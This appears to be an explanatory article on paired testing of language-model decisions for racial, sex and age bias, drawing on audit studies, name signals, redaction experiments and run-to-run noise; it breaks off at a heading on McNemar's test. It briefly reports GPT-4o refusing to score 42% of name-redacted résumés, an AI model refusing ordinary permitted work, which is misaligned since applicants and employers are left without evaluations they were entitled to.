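# Paired testing of language-model decisions: what changing one detail reveals about the criteria applied

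## Paired testing, from job applicants to language models

A paired test of a language model compares its decisions on two cases that differ in one chosen detail. Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications and receives two for the same amount. Each applicant earns $52,000 a year, has held the same job for six years, and missed one credit-card payment last spring. One is named Emily Walsh and the other Lakisha Washington. The model approves Walsh and refuses Washington. The obvious explanation is the name and the race it suggests, but a model may also give different answers to the same form, so the bank cannot tell from a single pair whether the name made the difference.

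Race, like sex and age, is a protected attribute, meaning that the law restricts decisions based on it. AI developers, journalists and academics now run paired tests on hiring, lending and benefit decisions made by language models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published one such evaluation in 2023, and Bloomberg's reporters later ran a résumé study on an OpenAI model. British researchers were using a version of the method on human employers by 1970, and researchers in later field studies faced many of the problems that testers of models face now.

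### Fictitious applicants, real employers

Ordinary labour surveys cannot establish whether employers discriminate. A researcher may find a Black and a White worker with the same schooling and experience but different pay, yet the employer saw things that the survey left out, and any of them might explain the difference. To address this, researchers ran audit studies, in which they matched pairs of testers on height, dialect, dress and hairstyle, trained them for several days, and had both apply for the same job. The minority testers tended to do worse. Critics, including the economist James Heckman, doubted that any training could make two people alike. The testers also knew the purpose of the study, and those who expected employers to discriminate may have unintentionally behaved in ways that confirmed the expectation.

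Applicants who exist only on paper avoid both difficulties. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with close to 5,000 invented résumés. They took real résumés from job-search websites, removed the names, swapped in schools and employers from the other city, and sorted the results into a stronger and a weaker pool. Most advertisements got two résumés from each pool, and the researchers randomly chose one of each two to carry a distinctively African-American name. They drew the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and tested them on people in public places in Chicago. They dropped names like Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively African-American by frequency but were not recognised as such by many people.

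Résumés with White-sounding names drew callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with African-American-sounding names 6.45% of the time. The callback gap, meaning the difference between two groups in the share of applications that get a yes, was 3.2 percentage points. This result is better known in relative terms, as 50% more callbacks for White-sounding names. The "base of 6.5%" often quoted with the gap is the rate for African-American-sounding names, not the overall rate. The researchers estimated that a White-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight additional years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American-sounding names, a rise too small to distinguish from chance.

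Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer four different résumés, because an employer who received the same résumé twice under two names might well notice. They relied on random assignment to even out the differences between résumés over the whole experiment. This makes the average gap reliable, but the result at any single employer is much harder to interpret. At 83% of the advertisements, nobody got a callback. Employers favoured the White names at 111 advertisements and the African-American names at 46, and some of the 111 must have been reacting to the résumés rather than the names. The researchers also cautioned that a callback is not a job offer, and that the experiment varied names, from which an employer may or may not infer race.

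In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters reported a far larger experiment in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies, sampling up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Most jobs received eight applications in four pairs, and each pair had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. The researchers spaced the pairs a day or two apart so that employers would not detect the experiment. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. After adjustment for region, timing and the other details that varied between applications, the average gap was 2.1 percentage points, about 9% of the Black contact rate.

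Some later papers give a different number for this study. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites a gap of 1.6 points within employers, but the average gap that Kline and colleagues report is 2.1 points. They do report 1.6 for other quantities. One is an estimate of how much the racial gap varies between companies, based on how well each company's gap in one wave of applications matched its gap in the others (their main estimate of that spread is 1.9). Another is the gap for a single reference type of applicant, a man under 40 who lists no club, no pronouns and no associate degree. Neither is an average over all applicants, so 2.1 is the appropriate human benchmark to compare with a model.

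The paper's most notable finding was how much companies differed. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black names, and expected about one of them to be wrongly identified.

### Two legal terms

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact, and a paired test bears directly only on disparate treatment. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, while disparate impact means using a neutral rule that harms one group more without adequate justification. Kline and colleagues give an example of each from lawsuits that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination claims, brought in 2019. In the disparate treatment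 case, employees at two stores of a retail chain allegedly told a man that the company did not consider men for sales positions. In the disparate impact case, a trucking company required applicants to take a physical abilities test that allegedly screened out more women.

The trucking company's rule could pass a paired test on names without trouble. A man and a woman with the same test score would get the same answer, and the harm lies in the scores. To look for disparate impact one has to compare how a whole pool of real applicants fares. A common yardstick is the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines, which treats a selection procedure as suspect when one group's selection rate falls below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, build their pass and fail thresholds around it.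 (Most of them work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, which has an interest in how such tests turn out.)

The four-fifths rule compares selection rates between groups, so it can't show whether race decided an individual application. Regulators apply the rule to one employer at a time, but as an illustration, the Boston and Chicago callback rates give a ratio of 0.67, which would fail, and the rates in the 108-company experiment give 0.92, which would pass. An employer in the 108-company experiment who decided even one application because of the race a name suggested would still have engaged in disparate treatment.

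### What changes when a model decides

Gao and colleagues applied the field design to 14 language models from eight providers. They made four pairs of candidate profiles for each of 6,006 real US job postings, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, but different first and last names. The researchers sent each profile to the model separately, in a prompt (the text a model responds to). The prompt cast the model as an HR hiring manager and asked for a one-word answer, "yes" for a phone screen or "no".

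With a language model, the two candidates can be identical except for the detail being tested, and the test puts nothing at risk. The model has no access to an earlier request unless the sender includes it in the new one, so it cannot recognize a profile it has already assessed under another name. Repeated requests don't tire the model or fill the vacancy, so a tester can submit the same case thousands of times, which no employer would tolerate, and repeat the test a month later.

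But a model's answers may vary from one run to the next. The model computes a probability for each possible next word and then picks one, and a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable word. Gao and colleagues used that setting and treated every decision as fixed. A tester can check this assumption by running some cases twice.

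Temperature zero also affects which differences a test detects. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 55% for Walsh and 45% for Washington. At temperature zero, Walsh always gets a yes and Washington never does. If the probabilities are instead 95% and 65%, the name has three times the effect, but both women always get a yes and the test detects no difference. At temperature one, where the model picks each word in proportion to its probability, it would refuse Washington about 35 times in 100 and Walsh about five.

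Many current models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. Gao and colleagues switched this off for the OpenAI models in their panel that had it. A company that leaves it on may get different results.

Providers replace their models every few months, and a test result describes only the version tested. In the same 2026 test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, had no gap that the researchers could distinguish from zero. None of the 13 models released in 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. The panel included only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that whole generation. Yashwant and colleagues argue that companies retrain their candidate-matching systems faster than anyone can put together résumé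 pairs by hand, and they propose having language models write the test résumés.

### Three claims that a test may have to support

A difference between paired cases can serve as evidence for three claims, and it is easy to prove one and announce another. The results for GPT-3.5-turbo are a good place to see them come apart. Out of 24,024 pairs, 1,396 were discordant pairs, meaning that the two versions received different decisions. In 953 of them the White name got the yes and in 443 the Black name did. Pairs with matching answers cancel out of the callback gap, so the gap is simply

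(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

The weakest claim is that the output depends on the changed words. If the model's answers at temperature zero do repeat, all 1,396 discordant pairs support this claim, including the 443 that favoured the Black name, because changing the name changed the answer in each pair. A tester making this claim needs to guard against chance, most directly by running both versions again, and to state what counts as output. Yashwant and colleagues ask separately whether a changed detail moves a candidate's score and whether it moves the candidate across the shortlist cutoff, since a score can change without anybody gaining or losing an interview.

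A broader claim is that the attribute is a criterion, a feature of the case on which the model's decisions depend in a regular way, whether or not its output mentions it. The 1,396 changed answers are not enough to show this. Names have many associations, and if the model were reacting to quirks of particular names, the changes would go about equally in both directions. Instead they split 953 to 443, and that imbalance, over thousands of cases and many names, is the evidence about race, or at least about racially distinctive names. Four of the later models had no clear racial gap but still gave different answers in at least 547 pairs each, so the names affected their answers with no sign of a general preference by race.

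A refused applicant will usually want to know whether the attribute decided her own case. A criterion that operates in general may have made no difference to her. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both names the same answer in 94% of pairs, so an applicant with a Black name whom it refused might well have been refused under a White name too. Conversely, a model with no average gap may have refused a particular woman because of her name. Finding out requires her application, the prompt, the model's version and settings, and an account of anything else that went into the decision, such as a loan officer who read the model's answer and could overrule it. A court or agency considering a single complaint needs this kind of evidence.

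The field researchers ran into the same limit with human employers. Kline and colleagues calculated that employers discriminated against Black names in at least 7% of all the jobs in their experiment, and in at least 20% of the jobs at the 23 companies they had singled out. Eight applications per job were too few to identify those jobs, or the applicants who had missed a call because of their name. A language model can process the same application thousands of times, provided that somebody kept the application, the prompt and the model.

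## How a test case signals race, sex or age

A language model that screens loan applications has only the words in the file as evidence of an applicant's race, sex or age, so a tester who wants to change one of those attributes has to change words. The words that convey an attribute are its signal. A tester can state the attribute outright, as in "a 40-year-old Black woman", or suggest it with a name, a pronoun, a club membership or a way of writing. Each of these signals can also change something else. To many Americans the name Lakisha suggests a social class as well as a race, and a volunteer post at a mosque suggests a religion as well as an ethnicity.

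A stated label brings the least baggage with it. Anthropic's 2023 evaluation used both labels and names, and the two gave noticeably different results.

### Anthropic's 2023 evaluation

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, wanted to test uses of language models that nobody had deployed yet, so they had a model generate the decisions to test. Starting from a few examples in finance, law, work and education, it listed 96 topics over several rounds. For each topic it then drafted a template, a paragraph about one person with blanks for age, race and gender, ending in a yes-or-no question for a third party such as a landlord or a judge. "Yes" always had to be the good outcome for the person. They instructed the model to write cases that leaned towards yes but included some reasons for refusal.

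The researchers read all 96 templates and removed 26. Some mentioned children, so filling in ages would have produced a "90-year-old child". In others, such as one about whether to issue a weather warning, a yes didn't benefit any particular person. The remaining 70 range from mortgages, parole and organ transplants to merchandise returns and figure skating.

Each template had blanks for the person's age (20 to 100 in steps of ten), gender (male, female or non-binary) and race (white, Black, Asian, Hispanic or Native American). Filling all 70 templates with every combination gives 9 × 3 × 5 × 70 = 9,450 prompts. A second set of prompts replaced the race and gender labels with a name and matching pronouns, but still gave age as a number.

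Each prompt ended where the model, Claude 2.0, had to write "yes" or "no", and the researchers recorded the probability of each word. The two probabilities added up to more than 0.99 on average, so other words had very little probability. Comparing probabilities also reveals differences that the answers alone would hide at temperature zero.

The researchers divided the probability of yes by the sum of the two probabilities, and converted the result, p, to log odds:

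log odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A "discrimination score" of +1.0 means that a group's log odds of getting a yes are 1 higher than the baseline group's. If the baseline group's probability of a yes is 0.50, its log odds are zero, and a group with a score of +1.0 has a probability of 0.73. If the baseline is 0.95, the same score means a probability of only 0.98. Log odds stretch the scale near 0 and 1, so an effect still registers when a group already gets a yes nearly every time, but a score doesn't correspond to any fixed number of extra approvals.

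The scores come from a mixed-effects regression:

y = Xβ + Zu + ε

y holds the log odds for all the prompts, and X and Z record which attributes and which decision each prompt contained. The fixed effects β are the average effects of age, gender and race over all 70 decisions, relative to a 60-year-old white man. The random effects u let the starting point and the effect of each attribute vary by decision, so parole can be harder to get than a refund, and race can matter more for one than for the other. ε is the leftover error. The discrimination score for Black applicants is the entry in β for "Black". Because every template was run with every combination of attributes, the researchers could also estimate the score more simply, by subtracting the baseline's average log odds from the group's within each template and then averaging the differences. This gave very similar estimates.

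When labels stated the person's demographics, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups over the white male baseline, and disfavoured people over 60. The pattern held across most decisions. When names replaced the labels, the racial effects became much smaller, and the effect for Black names was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect for non-binary people also shrank, but the researchers do not report a smaller effect for women.

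The age result needs some care because the rest of the template stayed fixed while the age changed. A case about a 30-year-old accountant with a few years of experience and a need for mentoring also ran with the accountant aged 100, which changes what the other facts in the file mean. Some decisions, such as those about organ transplants and enlistment, also involve reasons to consider age that have nothing to do with prejudice. Those decisions can't fully explain the result, because the effect of age was negative or neutral in almost all decisions. But an employer would learn more by comparing people aged 35 and 55, each with a plausible career.

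Tamkin and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts. One warned of legal trouble if the model discriminated for or against anyone. Another said the full profile was included because of a technical quirk, and asked for the decision the model would make from a redacted one. Both lowered the average score to about 0.15, and the decisions still correlated with the original ones at about 0.92. The correlation is worth checking because an instruction that made the model approve everybody would also bring the score to zero.

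These numbers come from a 2023 model, but Anthropic released the templates and prompts, so anyone can run the same test on a newer one.

### What a name carries besides race

One possible reason why names had less effect than labels is that the names were weak signals. Tamkin and colleagues asked human raters which race and gender most people would associate with the names in 198 filled templates. The raters gave the intended race every time for white and Asian names, but only 57.8% of the time for Black names, which included Jada Williams and Naomi Green. For non-binary names, they gave the intended gender 39.4% of the time. Weak signals may well account for part of the gap between names and labels for Black applicants, but they don't explain why Asian names, which the raters always recognised, also had less effect than the label "Asian".

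The other possible reason is that developers train models to respond carefully when a prompt mentions a protected attribute, so a label may trigger caution (or favour) that a name does not. If so, a test with labels could miss discrimination that occurs in practice, where a file is more likely to contain a name than the words "Black male". In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) looked for this by giving six cases of acute pain to four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Half of the main test stated the patient's race and sex, and the other half used only a name. With either signal, they found no difference between patients that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. This is some evidence against hidden discrimination in pain ratings, but weak evidence against it in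 opioid prescriptions, where the test could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

Names that signal race more strongly may also signal class. In its paper, Anthropic used "Jalen Washington" as an example of a Black name. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) found that people were less likely to perceive Jalen and Nia as Black names than DaShawn and Tanisha. Gaddis drew the names from New York birth records for 1994 to 2012. *Black Names Aren't That Simple*, in the sociology magazine Contexts, explains that these records include the mother's education. Highly educated Black mothers more often choose names like Jalen and Nia, while less educated Black mothers more often choose names like DaShawn and Tanisha.

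This puts the tester in an awkward position. If a test with Jalen finds nothing, the name may simply have failed to register as Black. If a test with DaShawn finds a gap, the model may have reacted to class. Nor is this a quirk of a few names. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, ran five surveys with between 1,004 and 5,631 respondents each. Americans tended to think that people with typically Black or Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class. For a loan application, that's about as relevant a set of associations as a name could have. (Some critics go further and argue that no experiment can vary race alone.)

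A tester can take these associations into account when choosing names. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides a database of perceived race ratings for 1,000 American first names and 21 last names. For 336 of the first names, it also includes ratings on 26 social and personal characteristics. A tester could use the database to find Black and White names that people rate alike on other traits. The ratings come from people, and a model may have different associations, so it makes sense to ask the model the same questions.

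Names also suggest age, because they go in and out of fashion. A test that compares Mildred with Madison is probably comparing two generations as well. A Hispanic or Asian name may suggest a recent immigrant, and so raise doubts about English or a work permit that the word "Hispanic" or "Asian" would not. Young and Matthews point out that a test with one name per group cannot separate the effect of the group from the effect of that name. Using several names per group partly solves this problem, but it does not help with an association that all the names share, such as class.

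### Pronouns, affiliations and dialect

A pronoun is about the cleanest signal of sex a tester can use, because changing "he" to "she" in a caseworker's note leaves the rest of the text unchanged. But pronouns appear only in text that describes the applicant in the third person, and most résumés are not written that way. In languages such as German, job titles have to change too, since a male consultant is a *Berater* and a female consultant is a *Beraterin*. Testers also tend to use pronouns together with names, as Anthropic did, so they cannot tell from the result which of the two mattered.

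Affiliations and interests can signal race or sex, but they can also be qualifications. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) had a model write one résumé for each of 100 job descriptions from Singapore. They added lines about languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to suggest a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. Across 18 models, the Chinese male version ranked highest most often, and the Indian and Malay versions tended to rank lowest. In head-to-head comparisons with a résumé that lacked the added lines, the best group's win rate was about seven percentage points higher than the worst group's.

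One of the male activities was a robotics club, which an employer might reasonably value. Tan and colleagues accept this, but doubt that it explains the results, because the groups ranked in a similar order in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. In a further test on four models, only the stated language differed, and the Chinese version won most often in all four, although none of the jobs required a particular language. This last result isn't decisive, because about three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, and a model may treat Mandarin as useful there whether or not the advertisement asks for it. Some testers signal race with a college, which can also be a qualification.

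Dialect changes more of a test case than any other signal. It can reach a model through anything the applicant wrote, such as a cover letter or a statement in support of a benefit claim. The usual citation is Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024), whose finding Young and Matthews summarise as models making covertly racist decisions from dialect alone. It is hard to know what the model reacted to, because rewriting text in another dialect also alters its grammar and formality. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) had a model translate requests into African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker reviewed the translations. "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss". The translation lowered the measured reading level of the prompts.

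Tonneau and colleagues compared dialect as a signal with first names, stated labels and earlier conversations by users of a given race and sex. They gave three models 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice. They also asked the models to infer the user's race from the prompt and allowed "unknown" as an answer. The table gives the share of prompts with a Black signal for which each model answered "Black". The ranges cover three lists of names.

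| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | almost never |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | never |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

The names in this experiment were the 50 most strongly associated with each combination of race and sex, but GPT-5.2 identified the user as Black at most about a third of the time. A test that finds no racial gap with names may therefore show only that the model rarely inferred a race from them. Leaving race out isn't neutral either, because Llama and OLMo inferred that the user was White from nearly every prompt that had no signal.

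The signals also differed on which group did better. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least two signals of race pointed clearly in opposite directions, and the same was true of sex. A test with a single signal would have contradicted the majority direction in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for sex. Dialect often went against the majority, and names rarely did. But the majority is only a reference point, and names may have had extra influence on it because the three lists of names gave nearly identical results.

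The experiment tested advice to users, so a bank or an employer can learn little about its own decisions from the sizes of these effects, but the dialect result is still a useful warning. OLMo never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet its answers shifted with dialect more than those of the other two models. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations. A model may therefore treat speakers of a dialect differently because their writing looks informal, without inferring their race. The speakers would still be better or worse off, but it would be wrong to say that the model responds to race. The obvious control would be a dialect associated with White speakers, but Tonneau and colleagues note that this would bring in region or class instead.

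### Taking the name out

Researchers can also test a name's effect by removing it. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) did this in a Japanese setting in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*. They had a model convert 60 real, anonymised résumés into the standard Japanese format, then gave each one 12 male and 12 female first names in turn, always with the surname Sato. Five models scored every version from 1 to 10 for two jobs, which were finance manager and secretary for the finance résumés, and doctor and nurse for the healthcare résumés. On average, résumés with women's names scored 0.162 points higher than those with men's names.

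The researchers then ran the same applications through a filter that replaced the name with a placeholder. GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the redacted applications, so the researchers left that model out of the comparison. For the other four models, women's names had an advantage of 0.139 points when the names were visible, and redaction reduced that advantage by 0.135 points.

Redacting the name was bound to remove any gender gap beyond noise, because the name was the only difference between the male and female versions and the prompts were identical without it. The noise was substantial, with 17% of identical pairs getting different scores even at temperature zero. The researchers could not have known in advance how redaction would affect the scores themselves. They found a change of only 0.004 points that was unrelated to gender, which is indistinguishable from zero.

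If redaction had lowered every score by half a point, perhaps because a file without a name looks incomplete, the gap between men and women would still have vanished and the filter would have looked successful. But an employer with a fixed cutoff would have rejected men and women who passed before redaction. Something similar happened with GPT-4o, whose refusals would have left many applicants without a score.

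The redacted version, which has no name, also helps show whether the model marks women up or men down. The gap between men's and women's names would be the same size in either case. In this study, the reported coefficients suggest that men's names scored about as well as no name, and women's names scored higher.

Hoffstedde and colleagues took their names from a dataset of children born between 2008 and 2022, so their doctors and finance managers had names typical of today's schoolchildren. Men's and women's names came from the same years, so age is unlikely to explain the gap. But the results may reflect how models treat candidates whose names sound unusually young.

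Before redaction, the researchers tried an instruction to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely. It reduced the gap by 0.023 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Similar instructions had worked well on Claude 2.0 in 2023. The two studies used different models, wordings and signals, so it's hard to say why the results differed. An employer who relies on such an instruction should test whether it works.

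### What survives redaction

Redacting names worked in the Japanese test because the résumés were otherwise identical. Real applicants differ in more than their names, and traces of the name sometimes remain after redaction.

The traces can arise when a model writes the résumé. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) paired each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 names and asked models to write a full résumé for each pairing. All the candidates were meant to be 40, so the researchers took first names from the statistics for 1985. They then deleted the names and personal details from the résumés, made gendered job titles neutral, and trained a simple statistical classifier to tell from the words in a résumé whether the original name had been male or female. On profiles it had not seen before, the classifier was right for 82.5%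 of the résumés by GPT-4o-mini and 87.7% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 50% for guessing.

The classifier could separate male from female names without relying on stereotypes. Both models preferred *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral German word for a specialist, when the name was female. For male names, Gemini leaned towards *Profi*, which is also neutral. A recruiter checking these résumés for gendered language would not have objected to either word. The same method barely separated German from Turkish names, with accuracy between 50% and 52% for the main models.

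If a language model writes the test résumés, as Yashwant and colleagues propose, and knows the name when it writes, the two versions may differ in vocabulary as well as in name. It is safer to insert the name after the résumé is finished. Anthropic's 2023 prompts may have a mild form of this problem, because a language model filled in the blanks, could tidy the grammar, and rewrote the question for the versions with names.

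In résumés that people write themselves, the more obvious clues are languages and pastimes. Tan and colleagues asked models to infer ethnicity and sex from their nameless Singapore résumés. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure that counts both missed and mistaken identifications and equals 1 when there are neither. Scores ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for sex. To find out which of the added lines revealed these traits, they tested one model, Gemini 3 Flash, with some of the lines removed. The language line alone was enough to infer ethnicity, and with none of the added lines the score fell to 0.130. For sex, the language line alone gave a score of 0.474, about what guessing would give. Adding activities raised the score to 0.774, volunteering to 0.861 and hobbies to 0.980.

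An employer could respond by deleting the language line along with the name. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested how much that would help. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, listed English as the only language on each, and varied only a closing section on community involvement and interests. The section suggested one of five backgrounds (Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese), either explicitly, through community ties, or faintly. Nine open-weight models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time overall, and every time when the clues were explicit. With faint clues, accuracy ranged from 8.6% for the weakest model to 69.0% for the strongest.

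A model that can work out an applicant's background does not necessarily use it. When Chen and Xiao had the models score the same résumés against the job descriptions, any effect common to the minority backgrounds was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100. Most of the models also shortlisted every candidate, but this is weaker evidence of equal treatment because differences between groups cannot appear when everyone is accepted. The résumés met all the mandatory requirements, and weaker candidates closer to the cutoff would have been a harder test. Tan and colleagues found gaps between groups in a different country and with languages listed, so the Sydney result cannot be assumed to hold for other employers.

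## Telling a real difference from sampling noise

A loan model that approves Emily Walsh and refuses Lakisha Washington might do the reverse an hour later. The results of paired tests vary partly by chance, which is called sampling variance. Its five main sources are the random choice of output words, small differences in computation that remain at temperature zero, the choice of cases, the choice of names, and the wording of the prompt. Running the same prompts again is the easiest remedy, but it works only on the first two.

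### How often a model disagrees with itself

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model changes its decision when nothing in the case has changed. They ran each of sixteen short patient histories ten times through a model acting as a clinician, from triage to paperwork. They compared every pair of runs of the same history on six yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether to admit the patient. The main model, which the calling software reported as Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different answers in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7%. The rate was 2.2% for escalation to intensive care and 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Overall rates for six models ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither size nor vendor explained the order.

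Most of the disagreement came from a few borderline decisions. In 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and outcome, the main model answered the same way all ten times.

In an earlier pilot with four patients, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rerunning the cases with an identical patient description changed 5 of 24 decisions. Changing the description to a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24. Without the first number, the second would have looked like a finding. (They later noticed that they had reworded one prompt in the baseline runs, so even the five is not a clean count.)

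They also worked out how rerun noise and a real effect combine. Suppose the model approves Walsh with probability p and Washington with probability q, and the tester runs each file once. The chance that the two answers differ is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

A pair is discordant when its two files get different decisions. The share of discordant pairs equals the average rate at which each file would get a different decision if rerun, plus the square of the name's effect. If one file has a 55% chance of a given decision and the other has a 45% chance, rerunning either file changes its decision 49.5% of the time, and the two files get different decisions 50.5% of the time. The ten-point effect therefore adds one percentage point to the share of discordant pairs.

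Comparing a pair with reruns of only one of its files can mislead. If the probabilities are 95% for Walsh and 65% for Washington, the pair differs 36.5% of the time, while two runs of Washington's file differ 45.5% of the time. A tester who reran only Washington's file would see less disagreement between the names than between runs of the same file, despite a 30-point effect. A count of discordant pairs no higher than the rerun rate is therefore not evidence of equal treatment. The count is a poor measure of a small effect, and the direction of the disagreements is much more informative.

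### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling, so the same scores for "yes" and "no" always produce the same answer, but the scores can still change slightly between runs.

A model computes its scores by adding long lists of numbers, and the computer rounds to a limited number of digits at each step, so the total can depend on the order of addition. If a computer kept three digits, adding 4 to 1,230 would give 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 would again change nothing. Adding the two 4s first would give 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240.

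The order changes with the number of other requests that arrive at the same time. The server handles them together as one batch, and the fastest way to divide up the sums depends on the size of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that this is the main reason hosted models give varying answers at temperature zero. Running the same batch again would give identical scores, but a customer cannot control who else is using the server. The scores change very little, so a decision changes only when "yes" and "no" are nearly tied.

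The company, an AI developer, asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words), and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company forced the sums into the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. Forcing the order slows the model down. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

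Caching, like batching, can change a model's output for the same prompt. To save time, servers keep their work on the opening of one prompt and reuse it for the next prompt that starts the same way. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), researchers sent requests one at a time, which ruled out batching with other users, and caching still changed some outputs. With the cache off, the outputs repeated exactly. Caching matters for paired tests because the two versions share all the text before the name. A fixed seed makes the random picks repeat, but it doesn't stop batching or caching from changing the scores. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) makes this distinction for batching.

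The size of the remaining variation depends on the model and the task. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models repeatedly at temperature zero and found that between 0.7% and 2.7% of items changed at least once. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), where models graded answers, lowering the temperature from one to zero cut disagreement from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Bellibatlu and colleagues found no disagreement at temperature zero in three of the four models they ran on their own computer. For a model on a commercial server, they still found disagreement in 22 of 960 comparisons (2.3%).

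These differences have fewer chances to affect a one-word answer than a long text. They have more chances if the model writes a chain of thought before answering, because an early change in wording can change the reasoning that follows.

Testers should also avoid running all the White names in the morning and all the Black names in the afternoon. Server load could differ between the two, or the provider could update the model in between, and either would appear in the results as a racial gap. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend mixing the versions in random order and recording the time of each request.

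### What more reruns can fix

Suppose a tester wants the average callback gap over many cases and names. As a rough guide, the uncertainty in that average adds up like this:

variance of the gap ≈ N / names + C / cases + R / (cases × runs)

N is how much the effect varies between names, C is how much it varies between cases, and R is the noise between runs of the same prompt. Running each prompt more times reduces only the last term. A tester who runs 20 loan files 1,000 times each will measure very precisely how the model treats those files but learn little about how it would treat others.

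In Bellibatlu and colleagues' first four patients, the model's rerun disagreement rate was 13.6%, and its answers never changed on two of the six outcomes. With sixteen patients, the rate was 8.7%, and answers sometimes changed on all six outcomes. More reruns of the first four patients would not have corrected the early results.

A gap specific to one pair of names will recur on every rerun, so only testing more names can reveal that it is specific to that pair.

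The formula leaves out wording because most tests use a single prompt. Their results apply only to that prompt, however many cases they include. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* found that altering its test items changed the results more than rerunning them did. A bank that has already fixed its prompt needs to test only that wording, but a researcher who wants to describe the model in general needs to test several.

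### Sampling answers or reading probabilities

Some services report the probability the model gave to each possible next word. A tester can then read the probability of "yes" directly, as Anthropic did in 2023, instead of estimating it from repeated answers.

Reading the model's probabilities directly takes one run of each file. Sampling would take about 390 runs of each to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 55% and 45%.

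The probabilities vary a little between runs too. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same questions on four models, batched with different sets of other questions. In all four, the variation was similar: significant for words with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller near 0 or 1. A single reading of 0.51 could therefore fall below 0.5 on another run, while a reading of 0.99 would probably stay close to 0.99. Fu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities from one run may be enough to estimate how unstable the output is. A tester could use this estimate to choose which cases to rerun.

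Reading the probability of "yes" or "no" directly works less well when the model writes a chain of thought first. The reasoning has often determined the answer by then, so the probability applies only to that chain of thought, and another run might have produced a different one. The tester has to sample the whole response several times and average the results.

Another option is to take a majority vote over several runs. In the clinical experiment, voting over five runs removed 39% of the disagreement between the main model's runs. But if the company using the model runs it once per applicant, testing the majority vote doesn't test the single-run decisions that applicants receive.

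### McNemar's test on 24,024 pairs

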